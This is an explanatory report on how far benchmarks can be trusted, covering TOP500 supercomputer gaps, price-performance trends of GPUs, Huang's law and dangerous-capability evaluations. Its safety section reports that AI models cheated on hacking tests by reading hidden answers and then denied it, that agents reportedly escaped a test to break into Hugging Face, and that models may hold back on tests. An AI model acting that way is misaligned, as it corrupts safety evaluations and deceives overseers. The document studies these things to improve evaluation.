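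Sources date the withdrawal differently. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts it at around 2021, after the US government placed Chinese supercomputing organisations under trade restrictions. Other accounts give 2022 or 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers* reports that Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, said Chinese colleagues had told him they were not permitted to submit. Two of the missing machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known abroad through scientific papers. Specialists have long believed that China had machines capable of more than an exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) well before one appeared on the list.

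China's count of 227 systems before the withdrawal was probably inflated. The Next Platform complained in 2019 that many of them were not really supercomputers, and that internet companies and their suppliers had submitted them. The count after the withdrawal was certainly too low, so the list exaggerates the decline.

Dongarra told Chik, in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, that the missing machines "alter the historical information that the list conveys". Their return also distorts it. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a Chinese machine called LineShine entered at number one in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops, and the combined performance of all 500 systems rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops. LineShine accounted for 59% of that rise.

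| | Growth over six months | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| All systems | 25% | 56% |
| Without LineShine | 10% | 22% |

Part of the jump from 22% to 56% reflects China's decision to publicize LineShine, though the machine is real and its calculations belong in the total. Analysts told Reuters that China probably wanted recognition for its chip design (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026). TOP500 (2026) reports that by November no other large Chinese system had followed and the ten leading machines were the same as in June.

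### How much of the slowdown is real

The combined performance of the Top500 list has grown more slowly than it used to. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) estimates that it would be about twice as high if the old trend had continued. Fewer machines are joining, too. In 2018, more than a quarter of each list was new, according to ServeTheHome (2022), but in November 2026 only 27 systems were new, the lowest number ever.

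Missing Chinese machines explain some of this, but the timing suggests they don't explain all of it. TOP500 (2020) described a flattening curve in November 2020, before any of the dates usually given for the withdrawal. Combined performance had grown from 2.22 to 2.43 exaflops in six months, or about 20% a year. That is close to the annual rate of 22% for the first half of 2026, excluding LineShine.

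A larger gap has opened among the machines companies build for AI. Most big cloud companies don't submit, though Microsoft has a system in seventh place. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if those companies submitted. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) says companies stay away because running Linpack takes a valuable machine away from paying work, and publishing the result reveals the machine's size to competitors.

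Pilz and colleagues concluded that neither the TOP500 nor MLPerf had enough data to show trends in AI computing, so they assembled their own list of about 500 AI supercomputers. They found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the top machine on the TOP500 grew 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. Over five years, those rates would give a nearly hundredfold gain for the leading AI supercomputers and a little over sixfold for the top TOP500 machine.

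Self-selection accounts for only part of that difference. The periods don't match, and spending on AI machines has grown faster than government budgets for scientific ones. The TOP500 also measures calculations with 64-bit numbers, while AI work mostly uses shorter ones, for which chips have improved much faster. LineShine, for example, came first on Linpack but fourth on a related test that allows shorter numbers, where El Capitan, the American machine it had displaced, was about twice as fast. The TOP500 can support a claim about the government and university machines that do submit, but it is a poor guide to the computing power available for training AI.

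### Scores left out of model announcements

A company launching an AI model decides which benchmarks to put in the announcement. Chipmakers do much the same with MLPerf. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia, AMD and Intel each emphasised the results that suited them in April 2026. But MLPerf's organisers publish every accepted result in one place, so a reader can look up the others, while scores that an AI developer leaves out of its announcement may never be published.

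Choosing which benchmarks to report differs from testing many private variants and releasing the best, because a single model takes many tests. Suppose a new model is no better than its predecessor on average, but its score on each of 20 benchmarks differs from the old one by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the company reports all 20 results, the average gain will be about zero. If it reports only the eight largest gains, the expected average is 4.6 points, and if it reports only the top five, it is 6.1, even though every published score is correct.

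If a developer that has always reported its best eight of 20 switches to reporting everything, its next model will look disappointing.

Selective reporting may have only a modest effect, since Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that models did better on the benchmarks whose scores developers had published. A missing score also doesn't prove a bad result. OpenAI, for example, gave detailed reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster can avoid much of the problem by choosing a list of benchmarks before a model's launch and recording which ones the announcement leaves out. Filling those gaps with scores from independent testers is better than averaging whatever scores the company chose to publish.

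### Remedies and their costs

Some organisers make publication compulsory, as Arena does once it starts testing a public model and as SPEC briefly did with its new suite before retiring the old one. These rules prevent companies from hiding a bad score after seeing it, but they can't make anyone enter, and they give a company that expects to do badly another reason to stay out. Compulsory publication could not have made Chinese institutions submit to the TOP500, because they were apparently under orders not to.

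Independent measurement doesn't require the maker's permission, but it is laborious and also has gaps. Pilz and colleagues ran automated searches that returned more than 20,000 websites and about 2,500 possible machines, which they checked by hand. They estimate that they still captured only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Their list covers about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers governments better than companies. Company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and public ones 1.9-fold, so missing more company machines could make overall growth look too slow. They also had to use the chips' advertised maximum speeds, because nobody had published measurements for most of the machines. Independent testers of AI models can at least run the tests themselves, but they have to pay for each run and can test only the models they can access.

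Medical researchers deal with the same problem by registering a trial, including what they will measure, before it starts. AI developers could likewise announce which benchmarks they will run on their next model, and at what settings, and then publish every result. Readers could then see if any were missing. But a plan can go out of date within months, as the recommendation of SWE-bench Pro did, and a company that follows it will spend money on tests it no longer trusts. If developers may amend the plan, they need to do so before they see the scores, and outsiders can't easily check that they did.

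## Estimating the cost of AI computing from product benchmarks

Forecasters have used scores from a consumer graphics benchmark to estimate price-performance, the computing performance that a given sum buys. They wanted to know when enough computing for human-level AI would become affordable. Ajeya Cotra's draft forecast from 2020, for example, assumed that around 2025 the computing power a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years.

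Modest differences in how fast computing price-performance improves can move a forecast by decades. Suppose human-level AI needs 1,000 times as much computing as a project's budget buys today, or about ten doublings. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the same budget will buy enough computing in about 25 years. Researchers have also estimated doubling times of 1.7 and 3.7 years for real hardware, which would make the wait about 17 or 37 years.

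Price-performance is now also used to explain why AI models have become so much cheaper to run. If cheaper hardware accounts for only a small part of the fall in price, better algorithms probably account for much of the rest.

### Price charts from a web archive

*2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), by AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, examined whether computing power per dollar was still growing tenfold about every four years, as it had for a quarter of a century. Assessing only the most recent five years of that trend requires far more accurate figures than assessing the whole trend.

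The group used the Internet Archive to recover old copies of PassMark's chart of the 50 best-value graphics cards. Each copy reflects prices at the time, so an older card could rank higher in later copies as its price fell.

AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile of each chart, roughly the third-best card, rather than the highest value. The highest values kept appearing and disappearing, but a real improvement sold in 2012 should still have been on sale in 2013. The 95th percentile was steadier, doubling every 3.7 years, or growing tenfold every 12 years.

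For comparison, the group took advertised peak speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia, mostly for Nvidia and AMD graphics cards. These gave a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years. Both rates were much slower than the old trend, and neither slowed further between 2011 and 2017.

### What could have gone wrong

AI Impacts acknowledged that PassMark's test was one "we do not know a lot about", and expected the trend in its scores to be more comparable with other measures than the absolute scores were. That expectation is reasonable if any error in the scores stays proportionally the same from year to year.

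Changes to the tests could also have distorted the trend. In similar PassMark data on processors, the high values dropped suddenly well before version 10, probably because PassMark had adjusted the test to measure those machines better. The group also found roughly fivefold differences between versions of Geekbench. A fivefold jump partway through a ten-year series would look like growth of 17% a year even if nothing had improved, and the whole PassMark trend was only 21% a year.

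Bergal's *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price* later avoided that problem by using only Geekbench 5 scores. Score per dollar grew by about 16% a year from 2006 to 2020, a rate of tenfold every 16 years. But this trend was for CPUs, so it can't confirm the result for graphics cards.

AI Impacts also admitted in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* that it might not have caught every error in "this cursed investigation". It said it had found many of them only because a calculation gave an unbelievable answer, so the remaining errors were likely to be ones that left the results looking plausible. An error that turned 16 years into 12 would be harder to notice than one that turned a tenfold gain into a thousandfold one.

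### Do the two measures confirm each other?

PassMark scores and peak speeds agree, and they are partly independent evidence. If card makers had tuned their drivers to PassMark a little more each year, PassMark scores would have risen faster than peak speeds, which come from the chips' specifications and don't depend on drivers. The prices also came from different sources. A large error in only one of the sources would probably have made the results disagree.

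A small error in the PassMark estimate might not have shown up when the two estimates were compared. A tenfold gain in 10 to 16 years means growth of 15% to 26% a year, so PassMark's 21% could be about 4% a year too high or too low and still agree. The two estimates also covered many of the same makers' cards over similar years and came from the same researchers. They looked hardest for errors when a result surprised them, so a second estimate similar to the first would have looked believable.

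For AI forecasts, the larger problem is that both measures mostly reflect 32-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 32 binary digits. AI models can often use 16 bits or fewer, which is less exact but faster. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) repeated the analysis with separate peak speeds for different kinds of arithmetic. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the chip on a graphics card, and FLOPS are calculations per second.) The time needed for a tenfold gain was:

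- 17 years for 32-bit calculations
- 10 years for 16-bit calculations
- 5 years for 16-bit "fused multiply-add" operations, which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step

Neural networks consist largely of such multiplications and additions, so the last figure was the most relevant to AI. The 2017 measures had agreed with each other, but they tracked something that was improving far more slowly. However, AI Impacts suspected that 16-bit arithmetic was partly "catching up" as designers gave it more of the chip. That kind of gain can't continue indefinitely.

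This follow-up also re-used PassMark data, taking 38,138 prices for 352 graphics cards rather than benchmark scores. A second set of prices, from the data-sharing site Kaggle, looked similar, but the PassMark prices appeared to be roughly a subset of it, which would make the similarity weak confirmation. The 17-year figure had a 95% confidence interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years, which covered sampling error but not the choice of which kind of price to use. Launch prices over nearly the same period gave about 13.5 years.

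### Later estimates

Several groups have since estimated the trend with larger datasets. The table converts all the results to doubling times.

| Study | Performance measure | Sample | Price | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | PassMark graphics score | 95th percentile of top 50 cards | Retail price at the time | 3.7 years |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | 32-bit peak | Mostly Nvidia and AMD cards | Launch price | 3.0–4.8 years |
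| AI Impacts, 2020 | 32-bit peak | Cheapest cards after removing the lowest 5% of prices, 2011–2020 | Retail price at the time | 5.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 32-bit peak | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | Prices from two earlier datasets | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 32-bit peak | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Launch price, not adjusted for inflation | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 16-bit peak | Same | Same | 2.0 years |
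| Epoch AI, chip sales | Peak operations × bits per number | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Estimated price paid | 1.7 years |

The estimated rate of improvement depends considerably on which GPUs are sampled. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years for all 470 GPUs, every 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month, and every 2.07 years for 26 models that AI researchers had used. Epoch AI warned that the last figure might partly reflect laboratories buying better chips over time, not faster progress in the chips. It concluded that a doubling time below 2 years or above 3 was implausible. Its later estimate from chip sales is 1.7 years, but that estimate covers a different period and uses a different measure.

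*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) narrows the sample to the chips that most AI companies use. They collected specifications for 102 GPUs but left about a third out of the price analysis because they couldn't find reliable prices. Large buyers negotiate privately, so a data-centre chip may not have a public launch price. Performance per dollar grew by 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31% for 32-bit. Adjusting for inflation would raise both figures somewhat.

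The sales-based estimate is the closest to what buyers got for their money. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew by an average of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, but very unevenly. It grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate is a weak basis for a long forecast because it covers only three years and includes one such jump.

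Even prices actually paid may not be comparable. Epoch AI used the price customers pay for Nvidia's chips, which includes Nvidia's profit, but for Google's chips it used what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offered about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025, partly because the Google figure doesn't include a profit margin like Nvidia's.

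### Gaming tests, peak figures and AI workloads

A chip's peak speed is the number of its arithmetic units multiplied by the number of calculations each can do per second. Nvidia's K40m has 15 groups of 64 units for 64-bit arithmetic. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, and the clock runs at 745 million ticks a second. The peak is therefore 15 × 64 × 2 × 745 million, or about 1.43 trillion calculations a second. The chip reaches this speed only if every unit always has numbers to work on.

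In practice, many units spend time waiting. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that AI training typically uses 20% to 70% of a chip's peak speed. If that share stayed constant, as AI Impacts assumed, it would not affect the growth rate. But memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Among the GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, 16-bit peak speed grew by 62% a year, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers, grew by only 23%.

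Suppose a task needs 60 seconds of arithmetic and 40 seconds of fetching numbers from memory, and the chip can do both at once, so the task takes 60 seconds. Suppose also that each new chip generation doubles arithmetic speed and raises memory bandwidth by 20%.

| Generation | Arithmetic | Memory | Task time | Gain in peak speed | Gain in task speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 s | 40 s | 60 s | – | – |
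| 2 | 30 s | 33 s | 33 s | 2× | 1.8× |
| 3 | 15 s | 28 s | 28 s | 4× | 2.2× |

The peak figure is nearly right for the first upgrade but badly wrong for the next, because after the first upgrade this task speeds up only as fast as memory bandwidth does. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory bandwidth per dollar grew by 7.8% a year. At that rate, price-performance for work limited entirely by memory bandwidth would take about nine years to double.

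Gaming tests measure real work, some of which depends on memory. But games have mostly relied on 32-bit arithmetic, and conventional graphics tests give little or no credit for matrix units, the parts of a chip that perform many multiply-adds at once. Nvidia introduced its version, Tensor Cores, in 2017. Gaming tests also run on a single computer, whereas Google trained its PaLM language model on 6,144 chips, which had to exchange results constantly. Nvidia's H100 has links for this purpose with seven times the bandwidth of a standard connection, but they don't benefit games.

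AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, had the best 32-bit price-performance in Epoch AI's 2023 dataset. A forecaster who used that figure to estimate the cost of a large AI project would probably guess too low, because some cheap cards lack the fast links or reliability a large system needs.

| | Gaming test | Peak figure | Measured AI workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number precision | Mostly 32-bit | Whichever format the analyst chooses | The format used in the test |
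| Matrix units | Little or no effect | Included if the analyst chooses that figure | Included as far as the software uses them |
| Memory bandwidth | Partly included | Left out | Included |
| Communication between chips | Left out | Left out | Included if the test uses several chips |

Measured AI workloads, such as MLPerf tests, suit a forecast about AI best. But no such test covers the whole period from 2007 to 2025, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used chips' peak figures. A sensible compromise is to use peak figures for the long trend and check recent years against measured workloads.

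### How shorter numbers look like progress

Shorter numbers take up less space on a chip and in memory, so the same chip can process more of them per second. These are approximate peak speeds for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, released in 2025. The first three come from Epoch AI and the other two from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

| Arithmetic | Trillion operations per second | Relative to ordinary 32-bit |
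|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 80 | 1 |
| Matrix units, 19-bit | 1,200 | 15 |
| Matrix units, 16-bit | 2,500 | 31 |
| Matrix units, 8-bit | 4,500 | 56 |
| Matrix units, 4-bit | 14,000 | 175 |

An analyst could report figures for the same chip that differ 175-fold. Switching to matrix units and a somewhat shorter number format accounts for a factor of about 15, and shortening the numbers further to 4 bits accounts for another factor of nearly 12.

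In a time series that mixes number formats, this difference appears as growth. Nvidia's K20X could perform 3.9 trillion 32-bit operations a second in November 2012. Blackwell Ultra's 32-bit speed is 21 times as high, a gain of 27% a year over almost 13 years. Using the newer chip's 4-bit speed instead raises the gain to about 3,600-fold, or 90% a year, and shortens the doubling time from 2.9 years to 1.1.

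Some of this extra growth is useful. A company that can run its model with 4-bit numbers and lose little quality gets more answers per chip. However, training often needs higher precision, and the gain can't be repeated many times. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave one bit.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) used Epoch AI's hardware data to measure how the choice of number format affects estimates of price decline. The price of a given computing speed fell by 30% a year when every data-centre GPU was rated at its 16-bit speed, and by 41% when each was rated at its speed in the shortest format its matrix units supported. Performance per dollar therefore rose by 43% a year on the first measure and 69% on the second.

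One remedy is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits, as Epoch AI did in its sales-based estimate. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long then gets the same score in both formats. This works less well for Blackwell Ultra, whose 4-bit speed is about 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, so its score is still 56% higher in the 4-bit format.

### Huang's law

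The best-known claim about GPU progress is Huang's law, which is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and has had several versions. Epoch AI uses Huang's own, a 25-fold improvement every five years. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes a looser version from the Wall Street Journal in 2020, in which the performance of AI chips "more than double[s]" every two years. Exactly doubling every two years would give less than a sixfold gain in five years.

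In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, presented a thousandfold gain over about ten years. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, an article on Nvidia's own blog, breaks it down:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (more complex instructions) × 2 (sparsity) × 2.5 (manufacturing) = 1,000

Sparsity means skipping some of the zeros in a model, which helps only if the zeros are in the right pattern. Without the change in number formats, the gain would be 62.5-fold, or about 51% a year instead of 100%. Dally's Hot Chips slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), label the vertical axis as 8-bit operations, but the line starts with the K20X's 32-bit speed.

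A later version of the chart in a National Academies presentation adds Nvidia's B200 chip, extending the gain to 5,000-fold in 12 years. The B200's figure is five times that of its predecessor, the H100. According to the slide, moving to 4-bit numbers contributed a factor of about 2, doubling the silicon contributed about another 2, and better manufacturing contributed only about 1.2.

Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law for mixing number formats and relying on a handful of chips. They examined a 2024 version that compared a 16-bit speed of 19 trillion operations a second in 2016 with a 4-bit speed of 20,000 trillion in 2024, including sparsity, which implies growth of 138% a year. With Epoch AI's figure of 2,200 trillion for the B200's 16-bit speed without sparsity, growth would be about 81% a year. Progress was therefore very fast even on a consistent measure, largely because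 of matrix units, but the 138% figure overstated it.

Their own 16-bit series also changes format, since it uses 32-bit speeds for chips from before 2016. They argue that this is justified because those chips had no faster way to do 16-bit work. The improvement was real for someone who needed only 16-bit precision, but a forecaster should still treat it as a one-time gain, like the arrival of matrix units.

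Huang's law also leaves out price. Launch prices in the full Nvidia dataset rose by about 15% a year, so even a consistent version of the law would overstate how quickly computing became cheaper.

### Separating hardware from algorithms

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses a hardware trend to estimate how quickly algorithms are improving. It attributes the falling price of a given AI ability to chips that offer more for the money, sellers that accept lower profits, and algorithms that need less computing. Dividing the total price reduction by the reductions due to chips and lower profits leaves the contribution of algorithms.

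They started with the price of running a whole benchmark. This is the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model reads and writes, multiplied by the lowest price any provider charged for them. Epoch AI supplied the token counts, and old prices came from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. The data ran from April 2024 to November 2025. The team then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

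log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × adjusted score + β₂ × time

The adjustment stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. The equation controls for the score, so β₂ measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time.

The team used open-weight models to reduce the effect of profits, because any company can download and host them, and competition keeps prices near cost. It also kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year. Adjusting for hardware gave an estimate of 3.2-fold algorithmic progress a year. A mathematics test gave almost the same result.

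The hardware adjustment contains a small mistake. It relies on Epoch AI's figure of a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, calculated from inflation-adjusted server prices. Gundlach and colleagues treated this as a 30% fall in price and multiplied 4.6 by 0.7 to get 3.2. But if a dollar buys 1.3 times as much, the price of a fixed amount falls by only 23%, so the correct calculation is 4.6 ÷ 1.3, which gives 3.5. The published figure is 9% too low, and the gap compounds over time. Over five years, 3.2-fold annual progress multiplies efficiency by about 350, and 3.5-fold by about 560.

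Choosing another hardware measure can change the answer more than this mistake did. The next table shows the same 4.6-fold fall in price divided by several estimates of the yearly hardware gain.

| Hardware measure | Yearly gain per dollar | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.08× | 4.3× |
| PassMark graphics score (AI Impacts) | 1.21× | 3.8× |
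| Leading data-centre hardware (Epoch AI) | 1.30× | 3.5× |
| 16-bit peak (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.41× | 3.3× |
| Shortest supported format (*To Store or To Regenerate?*) | 1.69× | 2.7× |
| Chips bought in 2025 compared with 2024 (Epoch AI) | 1.91× | 2.4× |

The last row covers roughly the right period, but providers also run models on older chips, so it probably overstates their hardware gains. The PassMark row is the least suitable, but using it changes the estimate by less than 10%. A gaming benchmark would have been good enough here because hardware explains only a small part of the total.

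Uncertainty about the fall in price matters more. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold a year, so algorithmic progress could be anywhere from 1.7-fold to 7.4-fold a year even if the hardware figure is exactly 1.3. The estimate also depends on which models are included. With all open-weight models included, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed gain from hardware, which would imply that algorithms became slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many of those models were built for other goals, such as speed. That is a good reason to prefer the narrower sample, but selecting models for their low price at a given score also favours ones tuned to that test.

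Algorithmic progress is estimated as what remains after the division, so inflated benchmark scores inflate the estimate too. Suppose a cheap new model matches last year's score only because its training data contained the questions, and a model that hadn't trained on them would cost twice as much to run at the same score. The real fall in price is then 2.3-fold instead of 4.6-fold, and the estimate of algorithmic progress drops from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold.

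Gains from shorter number formats can count as either hardware or algorithmic progress, depending on how the analyst measures hardware. Suppose a provider switches a model from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic and halves its price. A hardware trend based on 16-bit speeds doesn't include the gain, so the analyst attributes it to algorithms. If the trend is based on each chip's shortest format, much of the gain counts as hardware progress. Both choices are defensible, since 4-bit arithmetic needs suitable chips and methods that preserve the model's quality. But a forecaster who takes the hardware trend from one study and the algorithmic trend from another could count the same saving twice.

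## Drawing safety conclusions from tests made for other purposes

A forecaster can tolerate a benchmark that overstates every chip's speed by 30%, because a constant percentage error cancels out of a growth rate. A company or regulator making a safety decision usually needs to know a model's current abilities, such as whether it can already help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and a 30% error in measuring those does not cancel out.

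Showing that a model is not dangerous requires an upper bound on what it could do, and that bound must hold for skilled users with good tools and many attempts. To show that a model is dangerous, evaluators instead need proof that its test score predicts real harm.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose any model able to complete 60% of the tasks in a hacking test could seriously damage a hospital's network. Model A scores 35% with one attempt per task and no special tools, but would reach 65% with better tools and ten attempts. Model B scores 70%, but it copied the solutions to a third of the tasks from the internet and can complete only 45% without copying. An analyst relying on the reported scores would wrongly conclude that B could do this damage and A could not.

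| | The model cannot cause the harm | The model can cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst concludes "dangerous"** | False alarm, as with B. Typical causes are leaked answers and exams that reward book knowledge | Correct |
| **Analyst concludes "not dangerous"** | Correct | False reassurance, as with A. Typical causes are weak effort by the testers and models that hold back |

Tuning a model to an ability test raises its score, which makes false alarms about dangerous abilities more likely. It doesn't weaken the reassurance from a low score, because failing a biology exam after practising on it is stronger evidence of low ability than failing it unprepared. On tests of safe behaviour, a high score is the reassuring result, so tuning makes false reassurance more likely. A developer can train a model to refuse the requests on a known list, but the model may still answer the same requests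 when they are reworded.

Weak effort by testers has the opposite effect to tuning. If they write poor instructions, allow only one attempt or leave in place the safety training that makes a model refuse, the score understates what a determined user could get from the model. But a high score reached with little effort makes a safety warning more credible.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum. Saturation mainly removes grounds for reassurance, because a score of 98% is compatible with any ability above the level of the hardest questions. Such a score doesn't prove danger either if those questions were much easier than the harmful task.

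### Hacking contests

Many tests of hacking ability use tasks from "capture the flag" contests, in which players find a hidden piece of text to prove that they have broken into a system. Contest organisers wrote these tasks to rank human hackers. Cybench, which uses 40 tasks from four such contests, has become a regular part of AI developers' risk assessments.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, measured how far a pass on this kind of task can be trusted. It ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some individual scores were up to five times too high. The models cheated by looking up published solutions or reading the hidden text directly from the test system's files.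 Telling them not to cheat, with explicit penalties, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a US government check that found it in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave pass rates near 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating. Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

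Cheating on these tests can cause false alarms, because the models are worse at the set tasks than their scores suggest, but getting into a test system's files is itself a small act of hacking. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). An analyst who removed every dishonest pass and looked only at the corrected score would have missed the best evidence of danger.

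### Biology exams and laboratory work

Risk assessments also use biology questions. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, published LAB-Bench in 2024 to measure how useful models are for research. Anthropic and OpenAI have used parts of it when judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They have also used the Virology Capabilities Test, whose makers wrote it with misuse in mind. It has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in 2025.

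Making a virus takes laboratory work, which exam questions don't test, so those figures may be less alarming than they look. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

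| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The figures in the first row represent 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

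The trial is good evidence that a model scoring twice the experts' average on an exam doesn't make a beginner as capable as a virologist. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because the interval includes a gain of more than two and a half times. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those on sale now.

An earlier trial by Anthropic measured something different and got a more worrying result. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. But the groups were small, and writing a plan doesn't test the laboratory work that most people in the other trial failed at. So even a test built for safety can overstate the risk if it only assesses written answers.

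*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 1,300 members of the British public and found the same kind of gap in medicine. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of the written cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. Many of those using the models left out important symptoms or overlooked a correct suggestion. The comparison may understate what a determined criminal could achieve with months to learn how to question a model. It also has little bearing on agents that carry out a task themselves.

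Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, saying it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not shown that it was. Such a policy makes sense when a missed danger does far more harm than an unnecessary precaution. If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as the burden of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent it, they are worth having whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1%. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing that later model under the same safeguards, but thought the process behind such decisions was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

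### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the authorities assess with technical tools that include benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models in this class have extra duties, such as evaluating the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents.

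The European Commission can also designate a model that doesn't meet this threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of computing used for training, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the model's reach among businesses and the number of registered users. On benchmarks, the Commission is to consider how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use. The annex doesn't name any particular test or set a passing score.

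The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, like an Arena rating, so an exam that researchers wrote to rank one another's models suits it fairly well. Because the standard is relative, the classification alone doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

A company whose model is over the computing threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission invited such companies to submit benchmark results, including forecasts of results. Companies usually tune their models to look strong for buyers, but a company that wants to avoid extra duties would prefer a low score, which it can get simply by testing carelessly.

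### Safetywashing

Other benchmarks are presented as direct measures of safe behaviour, such as honesty or sound moral judgement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether these tests measure anything apart from general ability.

1. Collect the scores of dozens of models on ordinary ability tests such as MMLU.
2. Use principal component analysis to combine those scores into one number per model. In their data this number captured about 75% of the variation.
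3. Calculate the rank correlation between that number and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. A developer that trains a larger model will therefore usually see these safety scores rise, even without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents such a gain as progress on safety. The correlation was much weaker for a test of social bias, and it was negative for MACHIAVELLI, which measures unethical conduct in text-based games. On WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

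To see how to correct for ability, suppose that, across many models, each extra point of ability goes with 0.4 extra points on an honesty test. A new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor for ability and 9 points higher for honesty. Ability alone would predict a gain of 8 points in honesty, so at most about one point is left as evidence of better safety work.

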